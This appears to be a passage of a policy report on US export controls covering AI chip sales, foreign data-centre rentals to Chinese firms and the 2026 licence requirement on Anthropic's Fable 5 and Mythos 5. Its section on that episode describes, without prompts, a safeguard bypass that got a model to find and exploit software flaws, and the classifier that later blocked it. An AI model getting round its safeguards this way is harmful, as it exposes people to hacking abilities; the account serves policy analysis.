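### The cost to small designers

MediaTek can send TSMC a datasheet and proceed with production. A start-up without approval has to disclose its owners and product plans to a foreign government, then wait for several US agencies to agree that it is harmless. Large companies have export lawyers to handle this process, but a young firm with a single product may lose its place in the foundry's production schedule.

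Small designers were the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to Electronic Times. BIS had given them an easy way to show that their chips were ordinary, but in November it closed these routes to designers in the restricted countries. The newspaper also reports concern that Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers will suffer.

In January 2025, BIS expected 1,704 additional submissions from the changes, taking 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes each, which seems optimistic for completing the 21-question form and checking the answers.

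BIS may also have underestimated its own workload. It said it extended the April 2026 deadline partly to give itself more time to process applications, and it expected the extension to produce 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. These numbers are small for a government agency, but each request requires an interagency review.

### Has it stopped another Sophgo?

There is no public proof that it has. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. In the same letter he asked BIS whether it had found any diversion by foundries that had not followed the rule, so the committee evidently did not know.

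TSMC has become more careful. CSIS cites reports that it stopped shipping orders for packaging in Chinese facilities, even those owned by an approved packager. According to the House Select Committee on China, TSMC has also cut ties with other firms over concerns similar to those about Sophgo. But TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo three months before the rule existed, and as of August 2026 it still faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the case, which would make any foundry cautious. BIS also added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, as one of 16 companies in China and Singapore that it listed alongside the new rule.

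The lack of a second known case is weak evidence, since the first was discovered only because a private laboratory opened a Huawei processor. Huawei may also have less need for another front company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. SMIC has other customers, so the real number will be lower, but even a tenth of that output could match the 2 million dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC.

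## Renting computing power from abroad

A company can train an AI model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data centre, uploading its data, running the training job and downloading the finished model. Until 19 November 2026, a company in Beijing could do this in most countries without anyone needing a US licence.

### Why shipment rules miss a rental

Suppose that in early 2026 a Japanese-owned company near Osaka bought 5,000 H100s. The seller needed no licence because the chips were going to Japan, the buyer had no Chinese parent and no listed firm was involved. The company then rented all the chips to an AI developer in Beijing. The chips stayed near Osaka under the same owner, so everything the seller had checked was still true.

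Renting gives the developer less than owning would, because the Osaka company can cut off its access and the Chinese state cannot requisition hardware in Japan. Some people would tolerate rentals for those reasons, and because the money goes to companies outside China. But the developer keeps the finished model when the lease ends, and the US government is worried about the model.

Chinese companies had a second reason to rent computing power abroad. Beijing has limited imports of H200s in favour of domestic chips, but those limits don't cover chips located in Johor, Malaysia.

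### What Chinese companies rented

In one documented case, Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, supplied and ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, attributes this to The New York Times. Unlike Speedmatrix and YTL, Alibaba had its headquarters in China, but it did not have to buy the chips it used.

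If rated as B200s, the roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani was buying for ByteDance's use have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 in Jakarta have that of about 5,200.

These are individual deals, and a total is much harder to find. When BIS announced the new controls in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that advances in cloud computing had made remote access easier, but it gave no figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

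*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) contains the nearest thing to an estimate. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the capacity operators had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. He said operators may have reserved electricity years ahead, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's guess, and it concerns electricity contracts rather than chips. Operators also have a reason to sign for more power than they need, since locking in a price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it. The guess still suggests that Chinese customers were central to many operators' plans.

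### What section 744.24 requires

In its November 2026 rule, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This applies equally to data centres in Japan, Britain and Malaysia, although most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence anyway.

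"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For B200s, the limit is about 333 chips. Indosat bought its 72-chip racks for about $3 million each. A Chinese customer using such racks would cross the limit with the fifth, at roughly $15 million worth of hardware, which is little for a cloud company. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta come to about seven times the limit, and Aolani's order comes to more than 100 times.

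A customer can still do a lot below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 759 chips, the same training would take about five months, assuming the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. V3 is now two years old and well behind the best models, so the threshold probably keeps Chinese developers from renting a frontier-scale cluster in one place. But it doesn't limit how long a customer can rent a smaller cluster, so the customer can make up some of the difference in speed by training for longer.

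Liability depends on what the seller knew at the time of the sale. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a server maker cannot ignore a data centre's advertisements for Chinese clients. If the operator has no such clients yet, or hides them well, the seller may have done nothing wrong.

BIS made whoever has the chips responsible for licensing later changes in their use. An operator that signs a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive needs its own licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. It makes sense to have the operator check its customers, since it knows them better than a server maker does, but it also loses the contract if the check rules a customer out.

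BIS identifies a restricted customer by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as it does for chip buyers. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Singapore company cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka and give a developer in Beijing access to them. As with purchases, the test may miss a customer with hidden Chinese owners. Volvo Cars would fail it if it rented 800 H100s in Sweden, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

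BIS calls section 744.24 a logical extension of its existing controls, but it has kept renting chips easier than buying them. It reviews rental applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips abroad. Tencent therefore has a better chance of using 1,000 H200s in Osaka if a Japanese company owns them.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business. ByteDance, for example, needs huge amounts of computing power to rank videos. But a customer can switch the same chips to training a language model, and the operator may find it hard to tell which job is running without looking closely at the customer's work.

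### Two Chinese customers in Osaka

The threshold is clear enough when the Osaka company has one customer, but not when it has two unrelated Chinese customers, A and B, who both train language models.

| H100s rented | Combined TPP | Over the line if BIS adds the customers together? | Over the line if BIS counts them separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 400, B 350 | 11.85 million | No | No |
| A 400, B 370 | 12.17 million | Yes | No |
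| A 400, B 800 | 18.96 million | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the answer depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts computing power separately for each customer or as a single total. In its notice, BIS describes the new section as covering computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, which suggests separate counts, but its summary refers to data centres supplying "companies", which suggests a single total. Separate counts would fit the aim of keeping any one developer from training an advanced model, while a single total would stop a developer from splitting its order among subsidiaries or friendly firms. A careful operator will add its customers' computing power together until BIS says otherwise.

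The Osaka company could instead move B's 370 chips to a second site in Fukuoka. Neither site would then exceed the limit alone, but BIS counts "linked data centres" together. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected so closely that they pool their hardware, spread work among themselves and copy each other's data as if they were one data centre. Two sites that jointly run a training job would clearly qualify. The rule is less clear for two sites that share a billing system and hold each other's backups, as many cloud companies' sites do. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate.

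The limit applies to each data centre, so a customer can also spread its work among operators. Customer A could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and have 7,000. Training one model across ten such sites would be slow and awkward. Running copies of a finished model for users would be much easier, because each copy can work alone. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, but the threshold does little to restrict running them.

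### Services that already existed

Many data centres were already above the threshold when the rule took effect. To continue, their operators must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Applying by that date is not enough, so operators also depend on how quickly BIS processes applications.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is oddly indirect, perhaps for a legal reason. If a Chinese customer keeps using the same chips in the same way, with no new shipment, it is hard to say which transaction needs the licence. BIS can still deny the operator more chips. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that has to replace its hardware every few years, but a weaker one to a company that leased out a single building and plans no others.

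The rule's text also includes positions on whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these positions significant but "contestable". The firm has an interest in this view because it advises companies that might have to defend such rentals, but BIS's own past statements offer considerable support for it.

### Is remote use an export?

For almost 18 years, BIS had said that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reached this conclusion in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took a similar view of software. If a company let foreigners use a program on its US server, but not download it or receive any of the code, nothing had been exported. On this view,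 a data centre that rents out a chip does not export it, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

Members of Congress drafted the Remote Access Security Act to change this. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could control remote access as it controls exports. The House passed it in January 2026. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature to become law.

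*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS based its November rule on the 2018 statute instead. Section 744.24 restricts the sale or transfer of a physical chip because of how someone will use it, just as older rules restrict the sale of a machine tool to a missile factory. It does not call the rental an export. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small a share of the server's value those chips make up. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably but has not abandoned it.

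This approach leaves a gap inside the United States. Selling chips to a data centre in Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, and BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres. A Beijing developer that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside section 744.24, although other controls on particular users and uses may apply. American officials can at least demand records far more easily from a Virginia company than from one in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict such a rental directly.

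An operator challenging the rule could cite the bill and argue that the House would not have voted to give BIS this power if BIS already had it. The government could answer that it has long restricted exports according to their use, and that renting a chip to a Chinese developer is a use. The government has the better argument for new shipments, but its case is weaker for chips that arrived lawfully and have served the same customers ever since. Any challenge would be difficult because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for court review.

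### Responses in Washington and Malaysia

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to interpret the text and decide the applications. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

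Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries BIS singled out. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors in Johor had become choosier but had not left, and that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. Only 55 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating in November, so much of the damage may be data centres that are never built. Operators that already serve social media and online shopping companies are less exposed.

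The Malaysian government's first response was to cooperate. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify all 117 projects once Washington officially told it the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

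Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said it would not accept conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump the same thing in Manila.

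The two governments may disagree less than their statements suggest. Anwar described a condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia could go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition, so he may have meant a separate demand in trade negotiations. Section 744.24 also does not stop a Chinese company from investing in Malaysia, for example by building a data centre in Johor and filling it with chips outside US jurisdiction. A real conflict would arise if Malaysia declined to act against operators that secretly rented American chips to Chinese developers, because BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

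BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power. The rule applies in the meantime, and the deadline for existing services comes four weeks after comments close. The company in Osaka may have to decide whether it needs a licence before BIS has said how to count the company's customers.

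## Controls on AI models

A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train an advanced AI model can still use one that someone else trained. It can download a published model or pay a developer for access to one over the internet. The United States has tried twice to control who gets the strongest models. In January 2025 BIS wrote a worldwide licence requirement for the files that make up such models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two models from the American developer Anthropic, and lifted the requirement 18 days later.

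### Weights, code and access

An AI model starts as computer code that defines a structure of calculations. The developer then trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers in that structure, called weights, until its output becomes useful. A government could try to control the code, the weights, or the use of the finished model through an interface.

In 2025, BIS chose to control model weights. A model's structure and supporting code are often public, and a competent rival can work out much of the rest. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a Chinese developer with only the code would still need chips it cannot freely buy.

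Model weights are harder to control than chips because they are a file that can be copied. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can then make more copies for almost nothing. Someone who smuggles 500 H100s has to take the same risk again to get more. BIS feared that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Chip licensing can do some good even if it stops only half of the forbidden sales, but a licence requirement for weights achieves little once a single copy has spread.

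When a developer offers a model through an interface, the user sends a request, the model runs on the developer's server, and only the answer goes back. The developer can refuse the request, keep a record of it, or close the user's account, so access is much easier to take back than a chip or a file. Somebody who holds the weights, by contrast, can run the model unsupervised and can more easily remove its safeguards. The difficulty with interfaces is that a popular model can have hundreds of millions of customers, and the developer may know many of them only by an email address and a payment card.

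### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS created the control as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and gave it its own classification number, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers had not published them, if training had taken 10^26 or more operations. If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak speed during training, a plausible figure for a large run, the threshold works out as:

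10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

A cluster of 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months. DeepSeek's V3 took about one twenty-fifth as many chip-hours.

BIS set the threshold that high because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation of models to make cyberattacks and weapons development significantly easier. BIS acknowledged that the amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for what a model can do. A developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models as methods improve.

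Sending controlled weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 exempt allies. Those companies could have kept the weights in any country except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided they met BIS's security conditions. An American cloud company could have stored a closed model in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence, while a Malaysian company there would have needed one, and BIS would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial. American and allied companies could also have let their foreign employees work with the weights.

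The control extended to models trained abroad. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for model weights, which placed a closed model above the threshold under US jurisdiction if its developer had trained it on controlled chips. In principle, the rule covered models from Chinese companies as well as French ones, although BIS could hardly have stopped a company in China from copying its own weights.

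Published weights were exempt, and they also moved the threshold for closed ones. BIS did not control a closed model if matching the best published model would have taken more training than the closed model had received. For example, if matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that were not controlled, even if they were above 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available to everyone. BIS also let developers privately train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. The limit in this example is 10^26 operations.

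Any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model. A Chinese company that had trained a model on Nvidia chips could also have exempted its own weights from the rule by publishing them.

BIS gave two main reasons for not controlling published models. It knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations by January 2025, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds the practical reason that nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it.

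The rule placed no new restriction on access to models through an interface. BIS wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best American models while the weights stayed somewhere secure.

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also covered the control on model weights, so developers never had to comply with it. The November 2026 rule deleted that control, ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster, whose summary mentions no replacement.

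### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was essentially the same model as Mythos 5, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Government testers examined these safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

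On Friday 12 June, the administration contacted Anthropic about a way around those safeguards. According to Reddie, researchers at Amazon had found it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official as saying that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official, in a statement to Politico quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described export controls as "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

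At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign national, in any country. This included foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

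Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans in the United States, who needed no licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models stayed available. A chip seller that can't identify a buyer's parent company can refuse that one order, but Anthropic couldn't do the same because it was supplying a continuous service to users it could not tell apart.

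More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including employees of Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and on Tuesday Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access to the model. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt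 anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so Fable 5 stayed unavailable for longer.

A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to make chip companies get licences for certain Chinese customers. In the Anthropic case, it used one to deny foreign users access to two products by default. It refused every foreign user on 12 June, and two weeks later the government approved some by name. The department set up this regime far faster than the Diffusion Rule, which gave exporters four months to prepare, but published no comparable criteria for joining the approved list.

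### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic understood from officials that the bypass essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that no developer could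 yet guarantee unbreakable safeguards, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Spencer Fane describes the Amazon findings somewhat more strongly, saying the researchers also got Fable 5 to produce code showing how to exploit flaws. But the firm, which represented a customer suing the government, agrees with Anthropic that weaker models could reproduce the results.

If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone. The government may still have had reason to worry, because Fable 5's safeguards stood between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5, and a small failure can be the first sign of a larger one. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that, if the safeguards were easy to defeat, the model could pose the kind of risk that would prompt governments to intervene if another technology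 posed it. How easy they were to defeat is disputed, and the government has not published an assessment that would settle the question.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the assessment. BIS had not sent the letter for interagency review, which he said the rules did not require. Adding any company to the Entity List, by contrast, requires a vote by several departments.

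The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and some observers suspected that it had singled the company out. That is hard to rule out, but officials' concern about new models evidently went beyond one developer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of the second letter, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request.

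### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 export control statute, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

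Lawyers' main objection is that using a model may not involve an export. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, structure or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as outside the EAR, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that, had not become law.

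The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal a good deal. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The comparison works well for a casual user who asks a few hundred questions, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that asks millions to copy the model.

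Mayer Brown also points out that the statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not say which item Fable 5 was needed for. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as technology, for example if one contained information necessary for making a controlled product. Applying the controls to answers would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

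The letter was also much broader than the danger it described. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied worldwide, even to a Canadian lawyer drafting contracts in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for using that basis to justify a worldwide requirement.

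Unlike lawyers who thought the order was unlawful, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for it plausible, though he found the facts murky. The government's position was probably strongest for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, because staff who work directly with the weights receive the technology itself. It was weakest for ordinary customers, whose inclusion made the order's effect so large.

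One of those customers was Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and that the model's output was informational material, which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department could argue again that it is.

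### What replaced the licence requirement

Anthropic got its models back by changing Fable 5 and making promises. It trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The safeguards also block more harmless requests during routine programming, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. These requests go to an older Anthropic model.

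Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials access to its most advanced models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

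For the industry as a whole, Kessler pointed to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. Under the order, the government invites developers to give it access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release and to work with officials on choosing trusted partners for early access. By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covers. A model developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas a chip designer can calculate a chip's TPP before building it.

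When asked what would happen if the next developer did not volunteer for a review, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the reviews can be after what happened to Anthropic. A developer that skips the review risks receiving a letter three days after launch, but Anthropic received one even though it had cooperated.

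BIS could instead publish a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, once officials have identified which technical features of a model concern them. Every developer could then check its models against the same standard. The category would still depend on BIS's authority over access, unless it covered only the transfer of weights.

### Developers' own ownership rules

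American developers were refusing some foreign customers long before the June letter. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its policy to companies controlled by owners in countries it does not serve, wherever the companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

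Anthropic's ownership rule resembles BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, which applied to companies whose owners were on particular US government lists. Anthropic's rule instead applies to companies with owners in China or another unsupported country, whether or not any government has accused those owners of anything, which makes it closer to the headquarters rule for chips. Anthropic's rule also applies inside the United States, so it bars Chinese-owned companies in California that can still buy Nvidia's chips.

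The table compares the policy with the June letter, which applied according to the user's own nationality. The table assumes the user is not a permanent resident of the United States.

| User | Licence needed under the 12 June letter? | Allowed under Anthropic's ownership policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a French-owned bank in Paris | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen at a Chinese-owned company in California | No | No |
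| Swedish engineer at Volvo Cars in Gothenburg | Yes | No, as worded, because Geely owns most of Volvo |
| Singaporean at a local company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder | Yes | Yes, unless the shareholder controls the company in another way |

The ownership policy makes more sense than one based on nationality for keeping a model away from Chinese developers. A laboratory's ownership predicts how it will use a model better than the nationality of the individual user does. Nationality might matter more if the concern is an individual spy, but a spy can use an American's account.

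A private rule is also easier to introduce and apply. Anthropic needs no statute to choose its customers, and it can cut off an account within minutes of learning who owns it. But it can't compel a customer to produce ownership records or punish one that lies. A barred company can open an account through a friendly firm or a reseller, much as a listed company can buy chips through a front. The rule binds only Anthropic, so a rejected customer may be able to use a competitor's models.

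Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial reason to keep them from copying its models, apart from any concern about national security. A harmless company that fails the test can ask Anthropic to reconsider, but it has no licensing office to apply to.

The June letter may have prompted more private checks on users. HSF Kramer reports that, while the restrictions were in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, the government could bar them without taking the model away from Americans, which would make a new order less disruptive and therefore easier to issue.

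### Downloadable Chinese models

A user whom Anthropic refuses to serve can download a model instead. In late 2026 the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed American ones. The user needs no account, and the developer cannot switch off a copy on the user's computer. The US government cannot recall these models either, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published weights.

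BIS built this limit into the 2025 control by tying the threshold to the best published model. Controls on access have the same limit. A licence requirement can deny a forbidden user only the abilities that the closed model has and the best downloadable model lacks. If downloadable models catch up in six months, the requirement delays access to those abilities by about six months, even if it stays in place for three years.

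Six months can still be valuable, because an organisation with early access to Mythos 5 can find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have a model of similar strength. This is a good argument for a short delay with an approved list of defenders, as in the 26 June letter or the 30-day reviews, but a poor one for refusing every foreign user, since hospitals and banks in allied countries also have systems to repair. Axios reports that the loss of the two models set back the cyber defences of allies around the world.

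A refusal can also leave the government with less information. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards. A hacker who switches to a downloaded model leaves no such record with an American company.

Hardware is a more lasting constraint. The 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold all of V3. A laboratory can therefore run a strong model on few enough chips to smuggle easily. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once to search for software flaws, takes far more chips. Chip controls may therefore restrict the large-scale use of a downloadable model, even though no model control can restrict its possession.

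The gap between closed and downloadable models depends partly on who has access to the closed ones, because developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. If Chinese developers are improving their models this way, cutting off their access to American ones could widen the gap and make every other model control more useful. The size of the effect depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't easily measure. Distillation favours restrictions aimed at rival developers, such as Anthropic's ownership policy, over a ban on all foreigners. Ordinary customers in Toronto or Paris are not training competing models, and a sudden shutdown gives them a reason to switch to downloadable models, which nobody can turn off.

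## Smuggling, inspections and the capacity to enforce

Unlike a downloaded model, an AI chip can only be in one place at a time, so officials can in principle trace it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that US export controls rest on the assumption that officials can check users and uses after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. This is a problem both for blocking named firms and for licensing by default, because BIS can't blacklist a smuggler it hasn't noticed, and a licence condition does little if nobody checks it.

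### How chips go astray

A chip may have several owners before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers and others through server makers and distributors. The big distributors mostly supply resellers, and there are many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). A manufacturer isn't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless the manufacturer knew what the reseller planned or ignored red flags. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, but US officials may struggle to get its records or arrest its owner.

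Smugglers can name a false end user, buy through a genuine company that resells the goods, or route the goods through a third country. Many schemes combine these methods.

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

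### The Super Micro case

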